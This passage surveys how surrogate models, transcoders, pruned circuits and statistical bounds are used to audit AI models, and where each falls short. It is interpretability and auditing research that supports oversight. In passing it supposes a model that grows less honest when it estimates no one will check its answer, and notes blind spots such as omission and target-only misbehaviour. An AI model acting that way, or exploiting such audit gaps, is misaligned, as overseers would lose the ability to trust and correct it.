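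Chlenski and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper that agreement in predictions is "necessary but insufficient" for transferring insights from one model to another. The separate analysis supports "insufficient" but casts doubt on "necessary", at least if agreement means matching levels of confidence, because models whose confidence hardly correlates can still rely on much the same evidence. Output fidelity is still useful for choosing between candidate surrogates, because pairs of models with higher output fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

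### Fidelity to the model and fit to the world

Two models can also agree just because both are accurate. If each answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of questions. An auditor therefore needs to distinguish how well a surrogate matches the target from how well it matches the correct answers.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how far apart the two can be. He trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, and then trained a linear model to imitate the network's predictions. He measured fidelity as

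λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

where f is the network and g is the linear surrogate. The surrogate scored 0.92, so it reproduced most of the variation in the network's predictions. When he scored the models in the same way against the real costs, the network achieved 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the real costs did better than the surrogate, with 0.78. The surrogate had lost the part of the network's behaviour that made it better than a linear model.

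In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the 10% of homes in the lowest income range and the 10% in the highest. Its linear surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 both on ordinary homes and on those in the highest range. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network on ordinary homes but more accurately in the highest range, and the fidelity score did not reflect this reversal. In the lowest range, fidelity fell to 0.29, so a surrogate can also stop matching its target when the inputs change.

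A surrogate used to audit a model's behaviour needs to match the model faithfully, including its mistakes. If the target wrongly rejects some suppliers and the surrogate judges them correctly, the surrogate is more accurate but less useful to the auditor. In their work on risk scores, Tan and colleagues separated fidelity from accuracy by training one readable model on the scores and another on the real outcomes. An auditor who relies on a single surrogate can't tell from its accuracy whether the target is accurate.

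### When a surrogate finds the right sentence

Averages over a benchmark hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked more closely at how well Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could stand in for GPT-4o on BoolQ. For each question, they found the passage sentence whose deletion most weakened Qwen's own answer, and called the size of that effect Qwen's "support". They ranked the questions by support, which requires no access to GPT-4o.

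On the third of questions with the highest support, the passage sentence that most influenced Qwen was also the one that most influenced GPT-4o in 82% of cases. On the rest, the two models' sentences matched in 47% of cases. A random choice would have matched GPT-4o's sentence 29% of the time on the high-support questions, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. So some of the success comes from easy cases in which the passage repeats the question's wording. Five other closed models showed a similar pattern, with matches of 76% to 86% on the high-support questions and 43% to 53% on the others.

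Support is different from confidence, because a model can be sure of its answer without relying on any one sentence. Qwen's most confident answers were no more likely to rest on the same sentence as GPT-4o's. The high-support questions were mostly ones that Qwen answered "true", because a passage often states a true answer in a single sentence. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't reveal reliance on missing information. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a model that misleads people by omission.

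The surrogate was also much less informative about mistakes it didn't share. On high-support questions that a closed model got wrong, the top sentences matched in 66% to 80% of cases when Qwen made the same mistake, but in only 40% to 49% when Qwen was right. Auditors would probably have the same problem with misbehaviour unique to the target, since they can't find the reason for it in a surrogate that behaves well.

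Other researchers report better results with small stand-ins. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, wanted to reduce the cost of finding out which parts of a long prompt influenced a model's reply. They measured how much less likely a reply R to a question Q became when they deleted source sᵢ from the context C:

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Attributions from models with one to eight billion parameters correlated highly with those from a 70-billion-parameter target in the same family. The half of the sources that a small model ranked highest included about 90% of those that were important for the target's output.

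Sharing a model family probably explains only a little of this success. In Chlenski and colleagues' BoolQ test, attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them. The task may matter more, because answers to such questions usually depend on a few sources. The small models also scored the target's reply, so they didn't have to arrive at it themselves.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, report that explanations from cheap models can reach over 90% of the fidelity of explanations from the target model itself. Each explanation is a simple formula that predicts a model's answer from which words remain in a text. The paper uses "fidelity" differently, to mean how often a formula predicts the target's answers on altered versions of the text. On a sentiment test, formulas fitted to Qwen 2.5-7B correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers 89.6%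 of the time, compared with 91.7% for formulas fitted to GPT-4o itself. On exam questions, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%.

Two formulas can predict the same answers while giving individual words quite different weights. If the target keeps its answer on 85% of the altered texts, a formula that ignores the words and always predicts that answer is also right on 85% of them. The method also uses the cheap model only where it gives the same answer as the target and uses the target for the rest, though an auditor is often most interested in the cases where the two differ.

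The cheap explanations were still useful. When Liu, Yu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts, its accuracy fell below 80%. On the sentiment task, removing the examples that a cheap model identified as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random removal. This suggests that surrogates can be good at finding influential text, which an auditor can then test on the target.

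### Surrogates trained to match

Chlenski and colleagues compared models that had not been trained to imitate one another, so the figure of 0.451 is not an estimate for bridged sparse models, replacement models or distilled students, which might do much better. It applies most directly to an outsider who studies an open model because the target is closed.

Training a surrogate to imitate a target should raise output fidelity, but its effect on attribution fidelity is less certain. The usual loss for a student compares outputs on each training prompt but does not measure how they change when part of the prompt is removed. Research on image models suggests that this omission can matter. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) measured how much distillation and pruning distorted maps of the image regions a network relied on, and found that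 a modified training method preserved the maps better. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) added a term to the distillation loss that rewards a student for giving explanations similar to its teacher's. With this term, the students' explanations became more like the teachers', and their answers also matched the teachers' more often.

An auditor could try the same with a language model by adding a penalty such as

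λ Σᵢ (aᵢ(student) − aᵢ(target))²

to the student's loss. She would then have to measure attribution fidelity on prompts and deletions that she had not used in training, since a student could learn to match the target only on those.

A local replacement model matches the target exactly on only a single prompt. Deleting a sentence creates a different prompt, so the match is not evidence of attribution fidelity. To test fidelity, an auditor would need to run a full replacement model on the shortened prompt and compare the change in its answer with the change in the target's answer.

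Even a good score would apply only to the kind of task the auditor measured it on. Chlenski and colleagues studied questions with a few fixed answers and left open how to score the long, free-form replies that make up most use of language models. Scores can also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those from about two months earlier, because the deployed system had changed.

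### Choosing the measure to fit the claim

Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring a surrogate's fidelity at the level of the explanation an auditor wants to draw from it. If she wants to say how often the target recommends Norwegian suppliers, she should compare the two models' answers on prompts like those in actual use. If she wants to say that the target ignores a supplier's country, she should remove or replace the country in prompts to both models and compare how their answers change. These edits should be as specific as the claim, so if the claim is about the country's name, she should change only the name.

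Neither test is enough to show how the target arrives at its recommendation, because two models can respond to the same evidence through different internal steps. To show that, she would need to change corresponding parts inside both models and compare the effects. A 99% match in answers could support a claim about which suppliers the target recommends, but it would not show that the target ignores each supplier's country.

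## The same output from a different mechanism

A surrogate is mechanistically faithful to its target if it reaches its outputs by the same internal steps. Very different procedures can sort a list into the same order, and *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this example to explain why a transcoder could copy a layer's outputs well and still compute them differently. A faithful surrogate can leave out detail, but the steps it includes must be ones the target takes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the goal of research on networks' internal workings as finding understandable algorithms that are faithful simplifications.

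Olah argues that researchers underestimated this problem when they moved to transcoders. Many had been using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. An autoencoder may be unhelpful, but it only describes what the activations contain, not how the layer works. A transcoder replaces the layer's calculation, so it can be wrong about the mechanism even if its features are easy to understand and its outputs are accurate. Replacing a model one layer at a time gives some protection, just as a sorting program that had to match another's memory after every operation would have little room to work differently. Olah built a very small example to show that this protection is not enough.

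### A memorised data point

The target in his example is a single layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

He trained a transcoder on random inputs, in which each number was either zero or somewhere between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered the target's own features almost exactly, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each number. He then made a single point p, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a new feature of the form

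p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature responds to p and outputs p. The target has nothing like it, since it treats every number separately.

In a version with only three numbers, let p = (1, 1, 1), λ = 1 and b = 2. At p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature outputs (1, 1, 1), matching the target. At (1, 1, 0), the dot product is 2, so the feature outputs (0, 0, 0), but the target outputs (1, 1, 0). A test at p alone would not reveal this difference.

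The new feature forms because it is sparser. It produces the right output at p alone, while an ordinary transcoder needs three active features. Olah found that these features form only when a point is repeated and active features are penalized, and that the product of the repetition and the penalty determines whether they appear.

The three-number version exaggerates the error, because Olah's trained transcoder also kept features for the individual numbers, though it had shifted them so that they no longer responded at p. But an auditor who traced the transcoder's output at p would still conclude that the target recognises this particular combination. Language models probably do memorise some text they see often, and a feature for such text would be faithful. The auditor can't tell from the feature alone whether the target memorised the input or only the transcoder did.

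### Matching the Jacobian

The two mechanisms give the same output at p but respond differently to small changes. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the target's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), while the memorised feature's output becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each output changes with each input. At p, the two Jacobians are:

| | Target | Memorised feature |
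|---|---|---|
| Effect on output 1 of inputs 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect on output 2 of inputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Effect on output 3 of inputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore proposes Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, and it equals 6 in the example. Calculating it in full for a real layer would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and compares the results:

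‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

In effect, this nudges the input in a random direction and checks whether the two layers respond alike. It is equivalent to the full penalty when averaged over many random vectors. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly misaligned with the target's.

A transcoder can satisfy this penalty without becoming faithful. A feature with very large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it can still change the Jacobian greatly. Olah found that the tanh penalty described earlier for cross-layer transcoders helps significantly with this problem.

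Because of superposition, even a good transcoder's Jacobian should not match the original layer's perfectly. Suppose a layer spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help to represent other concepts. When the concept is present, Olah expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. A good transcoder should reproduce only the large component. Olah does not say what score a faithful transcoder should reach. He also asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting and to place low confidence in its claims.

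### How well real transcoders match

Researchers have since used the Jacobian to measure transcoders for real language models. They usually report the cosine similarity of the two matrices, which is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The memorised feature in the three-number example scores 0.58 at p.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similarity of only about 0.3 for a transcoder of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Features that closely follow a single neuron of the original layer matched this score on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. In the model's later layers, these features make up only about 9% of the total but account for 64% of the activity. The rest include many features with a clear meaning, such as particular two-word phrases, but the researchers are unsure how far the model itself represents these concepts.

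Part of the low score is unavoidable, because a transcoder's output can respond to changes in no more independent directions than it has active features. The transcoders Shabalin and Piotrowski used for Gemma 3 4B have about 47 active features per token, while each layer's input has 2,560 dimensions. The score also covers only very small changes, and the researchers did not test whether larger changes to a feature have the same effect in both models. Naming a different government in a prompt is a large change, so an auditor who wants to know its effect needs that test.

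Making transcoders bigger may not help. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured Jacobian similarity on Anthropic's 18-layer research model and found that it seemed to worsen as transcoders grew. They also describe transcoders that handled addition like a lookup table, with separate features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". The lookup table gives the right sums, but other research suggests that language models compute them differently, by arranging numbers geometrically and applying simple transformations.

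Their alternative replaces each MLP layer with a set of simple linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. Its Jacobian similarity was substantially higher than that of transcoders with the same number of active units, and was more stable as the replacement grew. The work is preliminary, and some of the transformations were hard to interpret.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on their sparse model, whose true features are known, and compared what each found with the vectors that the model's neurons write. On average, the transcoder's vectors were 53% more similar to the true ones than the autoencoder's. Transcoders therefore seem more faithful than sparse autoencoders, although this comparison does not show that they are faithful enough for an audit.

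### Two steps collapsed into one

Olah's transcoder replaced a single layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, features can write to later layers as well as their own. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026, listed at ICML) shows that such a transcoder can therefore skip steps that the target model takes.

They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

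- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network needs two steps because the second layer uses the first layer's output.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer, which formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four corrected the output when one of the pairs did not differ. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reproduced both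 outputs perfectly. Unlike the cross-layer transcoder, they had the right mechanism, because their second-layer features took only e, f, g and h as input, as the real neuron does.

The sparsity penalty explains the difference. Some first-layer features have to be active to reproduce the first layer's output. Once a feature is active, it can also write to the second layer with little or no added penalty, which avoids activating a separate feature there. If the training method limits only the number of active features, the extra writing doesn't count toward the limit. Anthropic's penalty also depends on the size of what a feature writes, but it is based on the length of one vector that joins all of the feature's decoder vectors. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of N layers gives a total length of √N, while N separate features would have a combined length of N (2 compared with 4 for four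 layers).

Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths separately, so that writing to four layers would be penalized as much as using four features. They had not tried this, but a commenter who had tried it on Qwen 3 models said it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest jumps but not shorter ones.

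The 16 inputs are all the inputs that the logical expression allows, but the network accepts any numbers. Suppose a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. Then e = 2 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The network outputs "true" although c and d are the same. The researchers did not report what their surrogate does with this input, but it could differ from the network, as a simple lookup table does. The table has four features, one for each true case, and adds up their activations. For example, the feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). The sum matches the network's output on all 16 inputs, but here all four features are 0, so the table outputs "false".

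| a, b, c, d | e + f + g + h | Network's output | Simple table's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The lookup table gives the same final output as the network on all 16 logical inputs. On the last input in the table, only the lookup table gives the logically correct answer. An auditor who studied only the lookup table would miss this fault and report that the network outputs "true" only when both pairs differ.

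### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for side effects that their explanation predicts. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders with matched training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, they traced the predicted token back through attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution came from features in the first two layers, while with ordinary transcoders the contribution built up steadily through the model.

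They also compared what the two tools imply about a single prediction. The MIT License, a standard software licence, contains a list of verbs in which "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". Gemma 2 is almost certain to predict this word. With ordinary transcoders, the prediction came from two groups of features, one for words related to selling and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The second group also responded to lists outside licences, activating on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 prompts without them. Steering this group against its normal direction made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers could not find these features in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

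The steering result suggests that the model uses something like the verb-list features, but the researchers accept that the cross-layer transcoder may be right about the licence and that the ordinary transcoders may have added a step that the model does not perform. Shabalin and Piotrowski offer preliminary evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders, in which the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the model (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They think this may help explain unfaithful circuits but describe the support as limited.

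Skipped steps could matter a great deal in an audit. Suppose a model first estimates how likely anyone is to check its answer, and that estimate affects how honest the answer is. If a surrogate maps features of the prompt directly to the answer, the estimate would be missing from the graph, and the auditor may see only that some prompts lead to less honest answers.

### Circuits that pruning creates

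Weight-sparse models have a similar problem at an earlier stage. An auditor reads a small circuit that Gao and colleagues' pruning method extracts from the sparse model, not the whole model. If the circuit works differently from the sparse model, even a perfect bridge to the dense target would not make the auditor's account correct. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori tested for such differences by comparing pruned circuits with the intact models they came from.

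He first tested pruning on a nonsense task. In the ordinary version of the task, the model must continue a text such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she" to match the name. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible model of English would have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. The nonsense task was harder, since the ordinary one took only about 10 nodes. But if pruning only uncovered existing mechanisms, it should not have found a small circuit for the nonsense task at all.

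Pruning can produce the same output from a different mechanism because switching off nodes changes what the network computes. If an algorithm can choose which of thousands of nodes to remove, it can build a new mechanism out of the ones it keeps. Drori points to earlier research in which networks with random weights did well on image tasks after researchers removed the right parts.

In other cases, the circuit did a real task in a way that the model did not:

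- For the ordinary pronoun task, the intact model had an attention head that looked mainly at the name. The circuit had no nodes for directing attention, so its head looked equally at every word. It still worked, because the pruning had kept only value nodes that respond to names and almost nothing else.
- In a circuit for telling questions from statements, one node was negative on questions and close to zero otherwise. In the intact model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.
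- In a circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", a node responded to female names with negative values. In the intact model, it responded to male names with positive values.

An auditor who labelled these nodes by what they do in the circuit would therefore label them wrongly for the model.

Drori's last test shows how this can lead to wrong predictions. The model read texts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. The two rules agree on these examples but give opposite answers when both names have the same gender.

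The intact model gave the correct pronoun 89% of the time when the names had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well enough on the pruning examples. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the names had the same gender. Performance on the original examples would not have revealed that these circuits had the wrong rule.

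One cause may be the model's final normalisation step. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and this step scales up what remains, so a few nodes that contribute little in the intact model can determine the answer. Drori tried holding the scaling at its values from the intact model, and the circuits became much larger. These circuits handled names of the same gender better in one model but worse in a smaller one, so the change does not solve the problem.

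Drori's results don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because he switched nodes off by setting them to zero, while they set each node to its average. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits in his models. He says averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. He also stresses that his findings concern the pruning algorithm and are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. Sparse models might still be easier to understand with a better way of extracting circuits, and the descriptions of single weights discussed earlier don't depend on pruning.

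Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because researchers don't choose a graph's nodes by directly optimising task performance. He had not tested this, and wanted someone to look for cases where a graph predicts the wrong behaviour on new prompts.

### Whether mechanism matters when outputs agree

The cross-layer transcoder study led to a disagreement about why faithfulness matters. A commenter on the researchers' announcement argued that an unfaithful circuit is a problem only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. They suggested testing the surrogate on numbers other than 1 and −1, since a difference there would make the example more convincing. Another commenter asked whether the circuit matters if one layer can do the task perfectly.

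One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

An auditor needs some evidence about mechanism even to support a claim about outputs, because a shared mechanism is her best reason to expect the surrogate and the target to agree on untested prompts. Even agreement on every input would not be enough to support a claim about the mechanism itself, such as that the target contains no representation of a loyalty.

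A difference in mechanism also matters when someone changes the model. In the two-layer network, only the second-layer neuron produces the final answer, and removing it breaks the network. The cross-layer transcoder has no active features in that layer, so an engineer who relied on the transcoder might think the neuron was safe to remove. Similarly, a developer who used a surrogate to find and delete a harmful mechanism could delete the wrong part of the target model.

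### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can check an account of a mechanism by changing the target's internal activations in ways that should make no difference if the account is correct. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes this check systematic. A researcher draws one graph of the model's real components and another of the proposed explanation, and states which parts correspond. The test then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that they are interchangeable.

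In Redwood Research's example, a model receives three numbers and outputs "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines the two results, and component C is irrelevant. The researcher runs the model on (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- The first number is greater than 3 in both cases, so the explanation implies that A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first.
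- The second number is greater than 3 only in the first case, so the explanation does not allow a swap for B.
- D should have the same result in both cases, so a swap is allowed.
- C should not matter, so its activation can come from any input at all.

The procedure works back from the output towards the input, making as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, and repeats this for many inputs. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. Redwood Research scores the result as a percentage, where 100% means performance did not change and 0% means the model performed as badly as if its outputs had been shuffled among the inputs.

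A swap of this kind in the two-layer network shows that the lookup table is an unfaithful surrogate. With the input 1, −1, 1, −1, the second-layer neuron receives a total of 2 from the first layer and outputs 1. If the final answer came straight from the inputs, as in the lookup table, changing what the second layer receives from e, f, g and h would not matter. But when the researcher replaces those four values with the ones for the input 1, 1, 1, 1, which are all zero, the output changes from 1 to 0. The surrogate is therefore wrong about the mechanism, even though its outputs matched the network's on all 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues recommend a similar test, which breaks the connection between two layers to see whether the later one depends on the earlier one.

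Redwood Research replaces activations with ones from another input because setting them to zero or to their average can give misleading results. Suppose a model relies on one component but has a backup that takes over when the first is inactive. Setting the first component to zero triggers the backup, and the model does almost as well as before, so the component seems unimportant. An activation from another input gives the model wrong information without triggering the backup, so the model's performance falls.

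A wrong explanation can still pass the test, as Redwood Research acknowledges, because the test only checks whether inputs that are equivalent under the explanation are also equivalent to the model's components. A vague explanation allows few swaps, so it passes more easily than a detailed one. And because the score is an average, a mechanism that matters only on very rare inputs would barely change it.

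### Random and adversarial ablation

A researcher who works on splitting models' weights into simple parts proposed another test in a comment on Drori's post. Pruning switches off every node outside the circuit at once, so their effects can cancel out. Suppose the circuit contributes +1 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and two nodes outside it contribute +4 and −4. Removing both nodes leaves the total at 1, so the circuit seems complete. Removing only the +4 node lowers the total to −3, and the model gives the wrong answer.

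The commenter suggests switching off random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A circuit passes only if it keeps working whichever of those nodes are off. This test would also remove the need to fix the normalisation. Without limits, the adversary could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes the adversary choose a single set of nodes for a whole batch of inputs. This prevents it from tailoring the damage to each input.

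It is not clear how strict such tests should be. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is roughly the right approach but may be too strict. His simpler check measured how many of a model's 20 most important nodes for a task appeared in the circuit, and every circuit he examined did badly. However, many of the missing nodes had no obvious meaning, and he suspects they only keep activations within their usual range. A circuit without them might still describe the part of the mechanism an auditor cares about.

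Drori suggests agreeing on a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. The 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found could shrink or grow under this test, because their method selected circuits for size and performance but not faithfulness.

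## Which guarantees carry over to the original

No surrogate copies its target perfectly, so an auditor needs to know how much of a finding about the surrogate still holds for a target that differs from it by a known amount. The auditor can work this out for any two models with a few short, easily proved rules, but each rule requires a measure of the difference between them that can be hard or impossible to obtain.

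### The largest gap and the rate of disagreement

Suppose each model has a safety score s(x) for every input x, such as its log-odds of refusing a dangerous request. If the surrogate scores at least m on every input, and the two scores never differ by more than e, then the target scores at least m − e on every input:

s_target(x) ≥ s_surrogate(x) − e ≥ m − e

If m is 4 and e is 1.5, the target's log-odds of refusing are at least 2.5, so it refuses with a probability of at least 92%. If e is 5, the guaranteed probability is only 27%. Only differences that make the target less safe than its surrogate weaken the conclusion.

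This worst-case rule could support a claim of absence because it covers every input, including any that an attacker might find. But e is the largest difference between the surrogate and the original on any input, and testing can only establish a lower bound on it.

The average-case rule is the bound given earlier for rare behaviours, and its proof is short. If the target misbehaves on an input, either the surrogate misbehaves on it too or the models disagree. Therefore

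P(target misbehaves) ≤ P(surrogate misbehaves) + P(models disagree)

The 3/n limit on the last term also has a short derivation. If the models disagree at a rate r, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. After a million tests without a disagreement, the disagreement rate is therefore at most about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a product that answers a billion queries could still disagree with its surrogate about 3,000 times, and the target could be the model that misbehaves in every one of those cases.

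A single disagreement in the million tests would raise the limit from 3 in a million to about 4.7. A grader who notices only half of all disagreements when comparing the replies would instead double it to 6 in a million.

### When the inputs change

A measured rate of disagreement applies to the mix of prompts in the test. Let p_old(x) be the frequency of input x in the test, p_new(x) its frequency in later use, and R the largest value of p_new(x)/p_old(x). Adding up over the inputs on which the models disagree gives

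P_new(disagree) = Σ p_new(x) = Σ [p_new(x)/p_old(x)] · p_old(x) ≤ R · P_old(disagree)

Suppose questions about a certain government made up 0.1% of the test prompts but 10% of the traffic during a diplomatic crisis. R is then 100, and the limit rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. The models could disagree on up to 300,000 out of a billion queries.

If a kind of input never occurred in the test, R is infinite and the rule gives no limit. The auditor can still get one by counting every such input as a disagreement. If these inputs make up 1% of the traffic and the rest is unchanged, the overall limit is about 1%, or ten million in a billion queries.

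Almost every long prompt is unique, so nobody can measure R prompt by prompt. An auditor has to sort prompts into categories and assume that, within each category, disagreement is no more common than it was in the test. That assumption fails if users start searching for prompts that break the model, because their searching changes which prompts occur within a category.

### From KL divergence to the chance of an event

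Researchers often report a KL divergence, not a rate of disagreement on a particular behaviour. To see what it implies, let A be any event, such as a reply that reveals a secret, and let the target give it probability p and the surrogate q. Grouping all outcomes into "A" and "not A" can't increase the divergence, so

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL

Call the left side k. It is zero when q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). Because q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, k grows at least as fast as 2(p − q)² as q moves away from p. This gives Pinsker's inequality:

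|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence between the two models is 0.01 for one token, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between their probabilities for any event to 0.07. Over a whole reply, the tokens' divergences add up, provided each is an average over text that the target writes. After 200 tokens the total is 2 and the limit reaches 1, which makes it useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

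The inequality for k is stricter, especially for events to which the surrogate assigns very low probability. The table assumes a KL divergence of 0.01 per token.

| Length of reply | Total KL divergence | Largest difference in any event's probability (Pinsker) | Largest target probability for an event to which the surrogate gives one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16% |
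| 10 tokens | 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 100 tokens | 1 | 0.71 | 9.5% |
| 500 tokens | 5 | No limit | 41% |

The 41% is a real possibility. A target could start a harmful reply 41% of the time where the surrogate does so once in a million, match the surrogate exactly otherwise, and still have an average divergence of only 0.01 per token over 500 tokens. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a difference below one percentage point for a 500-token reply only if the divergence is at most 0.0000004 per token, a thousandth of the 0.0004 that Mao and colleagues measured for their replacement model.

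### Computing the largest gap

The worst-case rule needs e, and Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, examine when anyone can compute it. They compare a model f with a reference model f₀ that people already regard as safe, and look for the input on which the two differ most:

maximum deviation = max D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

D measures the difference between two outputs. The certification set C should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. If an auditor uses her surrogate as the reference, the maximum deviation is e.

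For decision trees, the calculation is exact and quick. A tree gives the same output to every input that reaches the same leaf (an end point of its questions), so the calculation only has to compare pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that the same input can reach. Two trees with 20 leaves each require at most 400 comparisons, however many inputs there are.

The largest difference between two additive models is also easy to find, because the difference is itself additive. Suppose one model's curve for age ranges from 0.2 below the other's to 0.5 above it, and its curve for income ranges from 0.1 below to 0.3 above. If every combination of age and income is possible, the largest difference is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. For models that predict probabilities, this works if the auditor measures the difference in log-odds.

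A random forest averages many trees, and the number of combinations of leaves quickly becomes too large to check. Wei and colleagues use a search that gradually tightens upper and lower limits on the gap, and these limits are valid whenever the search stops. On census income data, the upper limit was tight enough to show that the gap shrank as they added trees to the forest.

They also consider models whose outputs change only gradually within a few known regions of the input space. A search by queries can then approach the maximum deviation, and its guaranteed error after q queries shrinks like

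(π/q)^(β/(d + 2β))

where π is the number of overlapping regions, d the number of inputs, and β describes how smooth the models are. With 25 inputs and β = 1, the exponent is 1/27, so halving the guaranteed error takes 2²⁷ (about 134 million) times as many queries. Even this result requires both models to be interpretable. If either is a black box, the guarantee is no better than if both were. Making the surrogate readable therefore doesn't by itself make its largest gap from an opaque target any easier to find.

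A large deviation is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. In one case, the search found that an additive model gave strangely low scores to a narrow range of capital losses, possibly because of an artefact in the model. In a simulated mortgage system, a new model favoured applicants who had asked for preapproval, even when their debts were so high relative to income that the reference tree would probably reject them. But some large deviations arose because the new model distinguished sensibly between applicants whom the tree treated alike.

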